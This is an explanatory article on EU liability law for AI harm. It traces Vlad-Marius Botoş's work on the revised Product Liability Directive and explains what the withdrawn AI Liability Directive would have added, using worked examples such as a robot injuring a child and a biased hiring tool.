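# Vlad-Marius Botoş, the EU Product Liability Directive and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

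## How three EU laws were meant to deal with harm from AI

Vlad-Marius Botoş, a Romanian liberal who sat in the European Parliament until July 2024, was one of two rapporteurs for the EU's new Product Liability Directive (PLD), which makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, including software. A rapporteur drafts Parliament's position on a law and leads its negotiations. Botoş shared the role with Pascal Arimont of Belgium, according to Parliament's public file on the law, *New Product Liability Directive*. Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right European People's Party, was rapporteur for a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive (AILD), which Parliament's *AI liability directive* lists as withdrawn in October 2025.

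The European Commission published both proposals on 28 September 2022. The Commission is the EU's executive, and it drafts laws that Parliament and the Council of national governments then amend and adopt. The two proposals cover who pays after an accident and what the injured person has to prove. A third law, the AI Act, was already under negotiation. It sets rules for developers and professional users of AI so that fewer people get hurt. The Commission designed the three laws to rely on one another.

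### Liability with and without fault

Suppose the handle of a new kettle snaps and boiling water scalds the owner. The owner can sue the manufacturer under no-fault, or strict, liability, which applies no matter how careful the manufacturer was. According to the European Parliament, the owner must prove that the kettle was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. "Defective" means less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect, so a kettle that merely boils slowly does not count.

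Now suppose the kettle has no defect, but a waiter leaves it on the edge of a table and it tips over onto a guest. The guest has no product claim, so they have to sue the waiter or the café. The general rules of EU countries usually require the guest to prove fault, meaning that someone acted carelessly or meant harm, and that this act caused the burn.

The waiter's case is fairly easy because people can see what the waiter did. When an AI system comes between the careless act and the injury, it is harder to trace how one led to the other. In the memorandum and recitals of its *AI Liability Directive* (2022), the European Commission worried about claimants having to show that a specific input, for which a specific person was responsible, led the system to produce the specific output that did the damage. The Commission thought this could be "excessively difficult, if not impossible" when a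 system is opaque, complex and autonomous. It also expected high up-front costs and longer proceedings to deter some people from claiming.

Both proposals were directives, which set a result that each of the 27 member states must reach by a deadline by passing or adjusting national rules. Article 5 of the PLD proposal, in the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), is typical in requiring member states to "ensure" that a person who suffers damage from a defective product is entitled to compensation. The injured person then sues under the national rules. The AI Act, by contrast, is a regulation and applies directly. The Commission preferred directives for liability because the new rules had to fit into national civil codes. It rejected a non-binding recommendation for the AILD because it considered countries with long private-law traditions unlikely to follow one consistently.

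### The design of September 2022

Apart from its outright bans, the AI Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems, which include tools for hiring. Most of these duties bind the provider, who develops the system and places it on the market. They cover the quality of training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Other duties bind the deployer, who uses the system professionally (the 2022 texts said "user"). Authorities can check compliance and penalise those who break the rules, but a fine does not compensate an injured person. The European Commission wrote that such requirements "do not provide individual relief" to people who have suffered damage. It called safety and liability "two sides of the same coin", because safety rules lower the risk without removing it, and liability deals with the harm that still occurs.

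A cleaning robot in a shopping centre shows how the Commission divided up that harm. If the robot's AI fails to recognise a child and knocks the child over, the robot may well be defective, and the family can claim under the PLD from its manufacturer or the AI's provider. If the robot works as intended but the shopping centre sends it into an area that the instructions rule out, the claim is about the shopping centre's fault and falls under national law. The AILD was meant to make such claims easier to prove.

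In recital 12 of the PLD proposal, the European Commission said that developers of software, including AI providers as defined in the AI Act, should be treated as manufacturers, whether the software was on a device or in the cloud. (Recitals are the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret its articles.) The company with the main duty under the AI Act to make a high-risk system safe would therefore also have to pay, without proof of fault, if the system turned out to be defective.

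The AI Act also gave courts a standard for judging that company. Under recital 33 of the PLD proposal, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Even a missing logging function would be enough where the law requires one. The court should also take a product recall into account, but a recall does not create a presumption by itself. Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Freshfields, read the adopted law in much the same way. In *EU Trends and Developments*, they advise companies that a breach of the safety requirements for high-risk AI "directly informs" a court's view of whether a product was defective.

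Under the AILD, a breach of certain AI Act duties could count as fault, and could then help the claimant obtain a presumption that this fault had led to the harmful output. Paperwork breaches would not have been enough. The Commission gave the example of a provider failing to file documents with an authority, which has no obvious connection with a physical injury. The AI Act requires companies to keep records on high-risk systems but gives injured people no right to see them, so the AILD would have let courts order companies to disclose them.

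The liability rules were also meant to support the AI Act. A company that neglects its duties under the Act risks a fine if an authority notices. With liability rules tied to the same duties, it also risks damages claims from the people it harms, and the Commission counted on this as an extra incentive to comply.

Each proposal preserved claims under the other. Recital 9 of the PLD proposal named the AILD and left claims under it unaffected, though the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a directive on liability for defective products* (2023), by Arimont and Botoş, deleted the reference. The AILD proposal left rights under national product liability rules unaffected. The Commission wrote in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022) that there was "no overlap" between the two kinds of claim. Their legal grounds do differ, since one rests on a defect and the other on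 somebody's conduct, but the same accident could give rise to both. For example, a family could have both claims if a shopping centre carelessly used a badly designed robot and it harmed them.

### Why two directives and not one

The Commission's stated reason, given in the AILD's memorandum, is that although the two proposals form a package, the claims under them "deal with different types of liability". The PLD covers producers' no-fault liability for certain types of damage, suffered mainly by individuals. The AILD would have covered claims under national law based mainly on the fault of any person, for any type of damage and any type of victim, including businesses.

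Someone rejected by a biased AI hiring tool has no physical injury, damaged property or lost data, so the PLD would not cover them. The Commission considered extending the PLD to such cases, and used AI recruitment software as an example, but decided that privacy and discrimination belonged under other legislation. The applicant would have to bring a fault-based claim instead. The AILD would have made such a claim easier to prove, but only where national or EU law already allowed compensation for that kind of harm.

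The two laws would also have bound member states differently. Under the PLD proposal, a country could not be more or less strict than the directive on the matters it covers. The AILD set only minimum requirements, so a country could keep existing no-fault rules that applied to AI, or existing rules that made defendants prove their innocence. The PLD applies to products of every kind, whereas the AILD covered only AI. In the European Commission's consultation on the PLD, most industry organisations, consumer organisations and legal experts strongly favoured keeping it neutral between technologies.

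These are good reasons for having two sets of rules, but it is less clear that they required two separate laws. The Commission does not seem to have examined this. The three options it compared for the AILD differed in how far they went to help claimants, and none would have merged it with the PLD. The Commission did try to keep the two sets of rules similar. The IAPP (2022), an association of privacy professionals, noted that both used disclosure of evidence and rebuttable presumptions, in similar wording.

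The Commission also had an economic reason for wanting to change national fault law. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an obstacle, making it the most cited external one. National AI strategies in Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal mentioned plans to clarify liability, and the Commission feared that each country would go its own way. It estimated that common rules would add between about €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. That forecast was imprecise, and it is better evidence of the Commission's motive than of what the directive would have achieved. The AILD was in large part meant to get businesses to use AI, on the theory that people and companies will trust a technology more if they know who pays when it goes wrong.

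### What Parliament had asked for in 2020

Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. On 20 October 2020 it adopted a resolution, led by Voss, that asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, meaning they would owe compensation for harm their systems caused even if nobody had been careless. This would have gone beyond product liability, because an operator runs the system and may have had no part in making it. Parliament also wanted to make ordinary fault claims easier to prove, and it suggested compulsory insurance for operating certain systems.

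The Commission considered three options for the AI Liability Directive. The first was only to ease the burden of proof. The second would also have harmonised strict liability for AI uses with a particular risk profile, backed by compulsory insurance. The third, which the Commission chose, was to ease the burden of proof first and reconsider strict liability later. The review was planned for five years after the deadline for national legislation, which was to fall two years after the directive took effect.

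The European Commission's public consultation on AI liability drew 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most business respondents thought strict liability disproportionate, though smaller firms were fairly open to making claims easier to prove. The Commission gave two further reasons for not proposing strict liability. National legal traditions differed, and the products for which it would make most sense, AI products that could endanger the public at large, were "not yet widely available on the market". The Commission also declined to reverse the burden of proof, which would have made defendants show that they had done nothing wrong, because it feared this would hinder innovation and the uptake of AI. It preferred rebuttable presumptions, which it called "the least interventionist tool".

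The Commission said in the PLD's memorandum that it had met Parliament's wishes "in large part", and the revised PLD did hold AI makers liable without fault. But Parliament's 2020 resolution was about operators, and for them the Commission offered only the AILD. Voss, who had led the call for strict liability, became rapporteur for the milder AILD.

### Where the AI Act stands in December 2026

Both liability routes draw on the AI Act's high-risk duties, which do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, came into force and postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, these include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.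 For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

The PLD has kept to its own timetable. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved forward by one day. The new product liability rules will therefore apply to stand-alone systems for almost a year, and to AI in regulated products for almost twenty months, before the high-risk duties that were supposed to inform them take effect. During that time, an injured person can still prove a defect in the ordinary way or point to a breach of other safety legislation, but cannot rely on a breach of the high-risk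 duties, because these do not yet bind anyone. For hiring and credit tools, this probably matters more in fault claims than under the PLD, which seldom covers the kind of harm they do.

A provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new date may keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. If such a system injures someone in 2029, the AI Act's high-risk requirements might never have applied to it.

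Machinery, which would include many robots, is no longer subject to the AI Act's full high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. This change should matter less to injured people than the delay does, because Schroeder and colleagues expect courts to treat a breach of the machinery rules like a breach of the AI Act.

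## The Product Liability Directive and what Botoş said about it

Suppose the cleaning robot in the shopping centre fails to recognise a child, breaks her arm and crushes her father's laptop. A second company wrote the robot's vision software, which runs partly in the cloud and keeps learning after the sale. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the final text of the PLD, sets out the rules for the family's claim.

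### What counts as a product

Article 4 defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software. Under recital 13, this includes software supplied by subscription. The vision software is therefore both a product and a component of the robot. A digital service also counts as a component if the manufacturer controls it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. For example, live traffic data in a navigation system counts, but internet access does not.

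Information is not a product under the directive, and recital 13 gives media files, e-books and mere source code as examples. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot is harder to classify, because the chatbot is software but the injury comes from the information in its answer. Courts will have to decide whether the directive covers such an injury.

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If the robot's manufacturer had built in a vision model published by volunteers, the family could sue the manufacturer, but not the volunteers, over a defect in the model. Charging a price makes the supply commercial. So does taking personal data, unless the supplier uses it only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a company gives a model away to attract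 customers for its paid services.

### When an AI system is defective

Article 7 keeps the test of expected safety and also treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the design, the instructions and any use the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as misuse by children or by someone who loses concentration. A warning label does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

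Article 7(2)(c) adds the effect of any ability to keep learning or gain new features after the sale. The European Parliament and Council of the EU wrote in recital 32 that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The robot's manufacturer could not defend itself simply by showing that the robot had learned its dangerous route after leaving the factory.

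A court normally judges a product by the standards of the time when it reached the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product afterwards, the date that control ended matters too. The ability to supply software updates counts as control, so a manufacturer may have to meet the safety expectations of a much later year. A better robot from a competitor, or a later update from the same company, does not by itself prove that the old version was defective.

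### Who pays, and for what

Article 8 lets the family sue the robot's manufacturer, and also the software company if its component made the robot defective. Each can be liable for the full amount, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the family can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, they can sue a fulfilment service provider, which stores, packs or ships goods for others.

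A distributor is liable only if the family cannot identify any of these companies in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same applies to an online marketplace that leads an average consumer to think it is the seller. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. The shopping centre only uses the robot, so the family cannot sue it under the PLD.

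Only individuals can claim, but they do not need to have bought the product. Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Financial loss alone is not grounds for a claim.

The father can claim for his laptop even if he also uses it for work, because Article 6 excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes. He can also claim for the cost of recovering his holiday photos, unless he can restore them free of charge from a backup. He cannot claim for files he uses for work, even if he also uses them privately. The new directive drops the old one's €500 minimum for damage (IEU Monitoring, 2024). Neither a contract nor national law may cap what the manufacturer owes the family.

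### Proving the claim

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the family. According to Commission figures cited in the European Parliament committees' report of October 2023, 53% of rejected claims failed because of problems with proving the defect or its link to the damage. However, about 60% of product claims between 2000 and 2016 succeeded.

Under Article 9, once the family has presented enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can order the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form, and the defendant may have to compile new documents from its records. The court must weigh the protection of trade secrets and can restrict who sees them. The defendant can also request evidence from the family. Article 9 does not cover evidence held by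 third parties, so access to the shopping centre's records would depend on national law.

The court presumes that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
- The family shows that the robot breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The family shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

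The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A robot that speeds up and rams a wall might qualify, but one that fails to detect a single child in a crowd is a harder case. Once the family has established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury if such defects typically cause injuries of this kind.

Article 10(4) covers cases that remain too difficult to prove even after disclosure. If the family faces "excessive difficulties", in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, they need to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is likely to have caused the damage. The court then presumes the defect, the causal link or both, depending on what they could not fully prove. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. The family has to argue that the case is excessively difficult, but they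 do not have to explain how the AI system works or why it makes proof harder. The defendant can challenge the claimed difficulties and rebut any presumption.

### The manufacturer's defences

Under Article 11, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence does not apply if the defect comes from software, an update or a related digital service within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive does not oblige companies to issue updates, but a company that could have supplied a necessary one and did not may have to pay for the resulting damage. If the shopping centre failed to install an update that the manufacturer had supplied, the manufacturer may still have a defence.

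The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. It has to show that even the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was on the market and within its control was insufficient, not just that it was unaware of the defect itself. This "development risk defence" could matter a great deal for AI, because developers cannot always predict what a system will learn. It is in tension with recital 32 on unexpected behaviour, and courts will have to reconcile the two. Member states may keep existing rules that remove the defence, or introduce new ones for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies it.

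A hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was defective, but the injured person's own negligence can reduce it, for example in failing to install an update.

The family has three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to hold liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and under recital 40, an AI system's continuous learning can count as one. The final limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The Commission had proposed 15 years and the committees had asked for 30.

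### How much proof to ask for

Parliament gave the PLD to its committees on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) and on legal affairs (JURI). Botoş became rapporteur for IMCO and Arimont for JURI on 31 January 2023. Members of the two committees tabled 387 amendments, according to *2022/0302(COD) Liability for defective products*, a page on the Parliament-tracking website Parltrack. The rule for complex products was one of the hardest points.

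In September 2022 the Commission had proposed that a claimant facing excessive difficulties should have to prove that the product contributed to the damage, and then show that a defect was likely or that it was a likely cause. Botoş and Arimont wanted a stricter test. In their explanatory statement in the committees' report, they favoured easing the burden of proof case by case, where it was "highly likely" that the product was defective and that the defect had caused the damage. They opposed "a general reversal of the burden of proof".

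The amendments in the same report went the other way and would have required a claimant to show only that it was "possible" that the product had contributed to the damage, and "possible" that it was defective or that the defect was a cause. The S&D Group, Parliament's centre-left group, took credit for this in *New liability rules for defective products fit for digital age*. One of its negotiators, Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, gave the example of parking software that malfunctions and causes an accident. The driver would have to prove only that the software might have been defective and might have caused the crash. She argued that an average consumer could not be expected to know as much as an IT specialist.

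Two members of the conservative ECR group, Eugen Jurzyca and Kosma Złotowski, objected in a minority position attached to the report that the text reversed the burden of proof. They also feared higher costs for businesses and consumers. The claimant formally still had something to prove, but a possible defect in a complex AI system is hard to rule out, so in many cases the outcome might have been much the same as if the burden had been reversed.

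The final law returned to "likely". It is still somewhat more favourable to claimants than the Commission's proposal, because it drops the separate requirement to prove that the product contributed to the damage. It also treats technical and scientific complexity as the main example of an excessive difficulty rather than the only kind.

How much this helps will vary by country, since the directive does not define "likely". The European Parliament and Council of the EU noted in recital 48 that national law "often calls for a high degree of probability", and the new rule should make a real difference in countries with that standard. It may add little in a country such as Ireland, where civil claimants generally need to show only that something is more likely than not.

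### Data loss and small software companies

Botoş and Arimont also wanted to leave data loss out of the PLD. They considered it "appropriately dealt with" under the EU's data protection laws. But those laws mainly concern the misuse and leaking of personal data, and a defective program can wipe someone's hard drive without leaking anything.

The committees kept data loss in but limited it to the destruction or "irreversible" corruption of data not used for professional purposes, with a material loss above €1,000. CCIA Europe (2023), a technology industry association, welcomed the narrower wording. The final law keeps the exclusion of professional data but drops the threshold and the word "irreversible". The €1,000 minimum would have ruled out many ordinary claims, since recovering a family's photos may well cost less than that.

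The committees' report would have exempted small software companies from liability whenever another company was liable for the same damage, but the final law lets the injured person sue them. Article 12 only allows a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product to agree not to recover the compensation from that company. The agreement does not affect the injured person's claim.

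The report lists 28 organisations and government offices that gave the rapporteur input on the draft, and 22 of them were companies or business associations, including Google, Meta and Amazon. The list also includes the European consumer organisation BEUC and a Romanian consumer protection office. The list is voluntary and does not show whether any of them persuaded the rapporteur.

### The votes and Botoş's statements

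The committees adopted their report on 9 October 2023 by 33 votes to 2. Voss, the rapporteur for the AILD, voted in favour. After the vote, Botoş said the new directive struck "a balance between the interests of citizens and legal clarity for economic operators", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' copy of Parliament's press release, *Better protection for consumers against damages by defective products*. He was referring to software and to data loss, which he had wanted to exclude in his own explanatory statement, and he probably meant to praise the compromise. Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs adopt their position* also quoted him as saying that the negotiators had included the key elements "dear to the various political groups".

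Botoş added that consumer protection agencies could help people build their case. The committees' report contained an article requiring member states to ensure that these agencies offered guidance. The final law keeps this only in recital 28, which does not create a duty by itself.

Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 14 December 2023. In the European Parliament's *Deal to better protect consumers from damages caused by defective products*, Botoş called the revision "long awaited" and said that all Europeans should have the same rights to compensation for damage from new products. But he also said that "it has to be done carefully, to ensure a balance and encourage innovation".

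The committees approved the deal by 40 votes to 2 on 22 February 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs give green light to European Parliament/EU Council agreement* (2024). The full Parliament approved it on 12 March by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Botoş said that day that the aim had been to "relieve the burden on victims of defective products", give companies clarity and take a European approach to new technologies.

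He had held similar views before the Commission proposed either directive. Parltrack's *Activities of Vlad-Marius BOTOŞ related to 2020/2216(INI)* lists amendments under his name from early 2021 to a parliamentary resolution on AI and consumers. In one, he proposed asking the Commission to update the rules on product liability and product safety for technologies such as AI. In others, he called for high standards of consumer protection, so that people would trust products that use AI, and for rules that would not hamper innovation.

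### Botoş and the AI Liability Directive

None of Botoş's three press statements on the PLD mentions the AILD. Parliament's press service wrote in the background text of its October and December 2023 releases that the "upcoming AI Liability Directive" would also protect consumers, but left this out of the March 2024 release.

He also spoke in the full Parliament on AI and consumers on 19 May 2021, on the AI Act on 13 June 2023 and on the PLD on 11 March 2024. Parltrack's *169 Plenary speeches of Vlad-Marius BOTOŞ* gives only the titles and dates, so he may have mentioned the AILD in one of the later two. He is not known to have commented publicly on the AILD, either while in Parliament or after he left.

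The closest Botoş came to taking a position was amendment 7 of the committees' report, which deleted the reference to the AILD from recital 9. National governments kept the reference in their negotiating text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2023). The final recital does not contain it.

The committees' report gives no reason for the deletion and does not show that Botoş or the committees opposed the AILD. The deletion probably made little legal difference, because Article 2(4)(b) of the final PLD preserves claims on grounds other than a product defect, including claims under national rules that implement EU law. If the EU had adopted the AILD, that provision would have covered claims under the national rules implementing it.

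## What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The AILD was meant to help with existing fault-based claims, mainly by giving claimants access to evidence and by letting courts presume part of the causal chain. It would have created no new right to compensation.

### Which claims it covered

Article 1 limited the AILD to fault-based claims that did not arise from a contract. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot could have used it against the robot's operator, but a company suing its software supplier for breach of contract could not. The AILD would not have applied to criminal liability, and it would not have changed the EU's liability rules for transport or its liability exemptions for online platforms.

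The harm had to result from an AI system's output or its failure to produce one, such as a missing warning. Recital 15 excluded cases in which the system only gave information or advice and a person then made the decision. The European Commission reasoned that AI does not make such cases harder to prove, because the harm follows from a human act.

An injured person's heirs or an insurer that had taken over the claim could also have sued. Article 6 would have allowed representative actions, in which one organisation sues on behalf of many people.

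### Article 3: access to evidence

Article 3 would have applied only to high-risk systems, because the AI Act requires detailed records only for those. Someone who suspected that such a system had harmed them would first ask the provider or user for the relevant evidence. If the provider or user refused, the person could ask a court for it before suing anyone, as long as they had enough facts to make a claim plausible. The court could order disclosure only of what was necessary and proportionate, and it had to protect trade secrets.

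Once a lawsuit had begun, the court could also have ordered a company to preserve evidence. It could have demanded evidence from a provider or user that the claimant was not suing, if the claimant had made every proportionate attempt to get it from the defendant. The PLD's disclosure rule covers all products, but it gives no access to evidence before a lawsuit or from third parties. The AILD would therefore have helped people find out whom to sue and whether suing was worth the cost.

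If a defendant ignored a court order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could rebut this presumption. Refusing the claimant's request before any court order would not trigger it.

### Article 4: the link between fault and output

In a typical AI case, someone makes a mistake, the mistake affects the system's output, and the output does the damage. Article 4 let the court presume that the mistake had affected the output, on three conditions:

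- The defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against this kind of damage. The claimant had to prove the breach unless the court presumed it under Article 3.
- It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output. The Commission's example was a system that someone uses outside its permitted area and that causes damage there.
- The claimant proved that the output, or the lack of one, had caused the damage.

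For providers of high-risk systems, the only breaches that counted were of the AI Act's requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and the correction or recall of faulty systems. For professional users, the article listed failing to follow the instructions and feeding the system irrelevant data, but breaches of other EU or national duties could count too.

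For high-risk AI systems, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. The Commission hoped this would encourage companies to keep good records and disclose them. For other AI systems, the presumption applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

Private users would have had more protection. The presumption would have applied to them only if they had materially interfered with the system's operating conditions, or had failed to set those conditions when they were required and able to. Switching on a robot lawnmower as intended would not have been enough. Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, gives the example of someone who interferes by putting the mower on a gravel path, where it throws a stone at a passer-by. In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2022),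 he considered it defensible to make claims against consumers easier to prove in such cases.

Any defendant could have rebutted the presumption, for instance by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. The claimant would still have had to prove the damage, its causal link to the AI system's output and, in most cases, the defendant's fault. National law would have continued to define fault and determine which kinds of damage qualified for compensation.

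### Article 5: the review

Article 5 would have required the Commission to collect information on AI incidents for the planned review of strict liability and insurance. The Commission would have had to consider risks to bystanders' life, health and property, among others, and publish a report, but it would not have had to propose a new law.

### A pedestrian hit by a self-parking minibus

A hotel attendant starts the automatic parking function of the hotel's minibus in heavy snow, although the manual says not to use it in snow. The minibus reverses into a pedestrian and breaks her leg, and she misses two months of work.

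Under the PLD, she can sue the manufacturer of the minibus and the company that wrote the parking software. She has to prove her injury, a defect and the link between them, with the help of the PLD's presumptions. If she succeeds, she can recover her medical costs and lost wages. She cannot sue the hotel under the PLD, because it only used the vehicle.

The AILD would have helped her sue the hotel. She would have had to prove that the attendant ignored an instruction meant to protect people. If the court then found it reasonably likely that the snow had affected the software, it could have presumed that using the function in snow led the software to miss her. Proving that this failure caused her injury would have been easy, since the minibus ran into her. National law would have determined which losses the hotel had to pay for.

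She might not have been able to use all of the AILD's provisions. Hacker pointed out that the draft AI Act did not class self-driving cars as high-risk. If the same was true of parking software, she could not have used Article 3 to obtain the hotel's or the manufacturer's records. She would also have had to convince the court that the link between fault and output was excessively difficult to prove.

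The hotel could have tried to rebut the presumption by showing that the software would not have detected her in dry weather either. But that would have strengthened her PLD claim, because parking software that fails to detect pedestrians in good weather is probably defective.

### A rejected job applicant

A company uses an AI tool to screen job applications. The tool's developer trained it mostly on men's CVs, and it automatically rejects a well-qualified woman. She loses four months' income but suffers no injury.

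The PLD does not cover her lost income, so she cannot sue anyone under it, even if she can prove that the tool is defective. Hacker argued that courts should sometimes treat discriminatory output as a defect, because the public expects AI systems not to discriminate, but the Commission disagreed.

The AILD would have helped her sue both the developer and the employer. Hiring tools are high-risk, so she could have asked both companies for their records and gone to court if they refused. In the Meister case of 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU equality law did not entitle a rejected applicant to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. Hacker thought Article 3 could, in theory, override that ruling. But she would have needed facts that made her claim plausible, and someone who has received only an automated rejection may not have any.

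A claim against the developer would have required her to prove that the training data fell short of the AI Act's requirements. In a claim against the employer, she might have proved that it ignored the instructions. The court could then have presumed that the breach led to the rejection. She would still have had to prove that the rejection cost her the income, which is hard if forty other people applied for the job. National or EU law would also have had to allow compensation for this kind of loss.

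If the tool had only ranked the candidates and a recruiter had made the decision, recital 15 would probably have excluded her case. The Commission's reasoning is less convincing here, because the recruiter may have relied on the ranking without knowing why the tool ranked her near the bottom.

The AILD's presumption applied only to fault-based claims, but the Court of Justice has repeatedly held that liability under the EU's equality directives does not depend on fault. Hacker warned that, on a narrow reading, the presumption would not have applied to discrimination cases at all. The Commission seemed to regard discrimination as a form of fault, but the proposal did not settle whether it was.

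### Did the two directives overlap?

| | PLD | AILD (as proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | A defective product | Somebody's fault |
| Defendants | Manufacturers and certain others in the supply chain | Anyone at fault, including providers, professional users and consumers |
| Claimants | Individuals | Individuals, businesses and other organisations |
| Damage | Death, injury, property damage and data loss | Any damage that national or EU law compensates |
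| Proof | Defect, damage and the link between them, with presumptions for the defect and the link | Fault, damage and the link from output to damage, with a presumption for the link from fault to output |
| Room for national differences | Little | Countries could favour claimants more |

A single breach of the AI Act could have supported claims under both the PLD and the AILD. If a developer trained a medical AI system on poor data, in breach of the Act, and the system's error injured a patient, the patient would usually do better with the PLD claim, which requires no proof of fault. For injuries caused by a provider's mistakes, the AILD would have added earlier access to evidence but little else.

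Hacker went further and called the division between a fault-based AILD and a "supposedly strict" PLD fictional. This exaggerates, because a manufacturer can be liable under the PLD no matter how careful it was. But in many AI cases, the claimant would have to prove much the same thing under either law, namely that the developer had not met a required standard.

He also expected confusion about which law to use. The AILD applied only to AI and the PLD to all software, and some companies advertise ordinary software as AI. Someone who believed the advertising could sue under the wrong law. Hacker suggested that if a company publicly claims to use AI, people should be able to sue it under the AI rules.

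### Were the PLD and national law enough?

Many EU governments doubted that they needed the AILD once they had the new PLD, according to the legal blog network LexBlog. They had some good reasons for doubt, since the PLD covers death and injury, which are the most serious kinds of harm, and national courts can adapt their fault rules to AI as cases arise.

Some national rules also help claimants more than the AILD would have. Hacker mentions that the keeper of a self-driving vehicle is strictly liable under German and French law, so the pedestrian might not need to prove the hotel's fault there. In discrimination cases, EU law already eases the burden of proof once the claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination. Companies would still have faced 27 different sets of rules under the AILD, because it left the meaning of fault, damage and causation to each country.

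However, the PLD does not cover purely financial losses like the job applicant's, or violations of equality, privacy or dignity by themselves. Businesses also cannot claim under it. If an AI system that controls freezers fails and ruins a restaurant's stock, the restaurant has to rely on its contract or on national fault law. Nor can the PLD be used against professional users who make mistakes with a sound product, such as a hospital that ignores the instructions for its diagnostic software.

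The AILD would have helped most with claims against professional users, because it dealt with a problem of proof that national law often leaves to the claimant. It would have done less for people with purely financial losses, since it could not require compensation for a loss that national law did not recognise. Its effect on discrimination claims would have depended largely on whether courts accepted that the presumption applied.

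### Critics who wanted more

Hacker called both proposals "half-hearted". He objected mainly that the AILD would generally still require injured people to prove fault. Even with a company's records, they would need to pay an expert to search the training data before knowing whether it contained anything useful. Companies could also comply with disclosure rules by handing over huge amounts of inconclusive data, a tactic he expected under the PLD.

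He found a more specific flaw in Article 4. In his example, a bank's face recognition software mistakes a customer for a robber and automatically freezes her assets, and she loses her home. Only a quarter of the images in the training data show women. The AILD could have helped her against the developer, because the poor training data may well have led to the mistake. But if the bank's fault was that no employee checked the result, the bank could easily have rebutted the presumption that its fault caused the output, because a check comes after the output and cannot change it. The AILD did not contain the presumption she needed, that a check would have prevented the damage. This was a serious weakness, because the AILD had most to add in claims against professional users.

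Article 4 also did not list the use of AI systems that the AI Act bans. Hacker thought anyone who supplied or used such a system should be liable for the damage it caused, without proof of fault. A study Parliament published in July 2025 also found both directives insufficient for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

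### The July 2024 update and the September 2024 study

Work on the AILD paused until the EU had adopted the AI Act, according to MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive*. In July 2024 the European Commission sent national governments an updated text. Most of the changes matched terms and article numbers to the AI Act; for example, "user" became "deployer". Two changes were more substantive. Deployers would be at fault if their input data was not "sufficiently representative", even if it was relevant, and failure to monitor a system became a separate item on the list of breaches.

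The update did not add the banned uses or fix the problem with human oversight. *The new impact assessment on the EU's AI Liability Directive proposal*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, criticised the proposal for neglecting both. The criticism about oversight is only partly fair, because the AILD covered a provider's duty to design systems that people can oversee. But the list lacked the deployer's duty to assign that oversight to competent staff.

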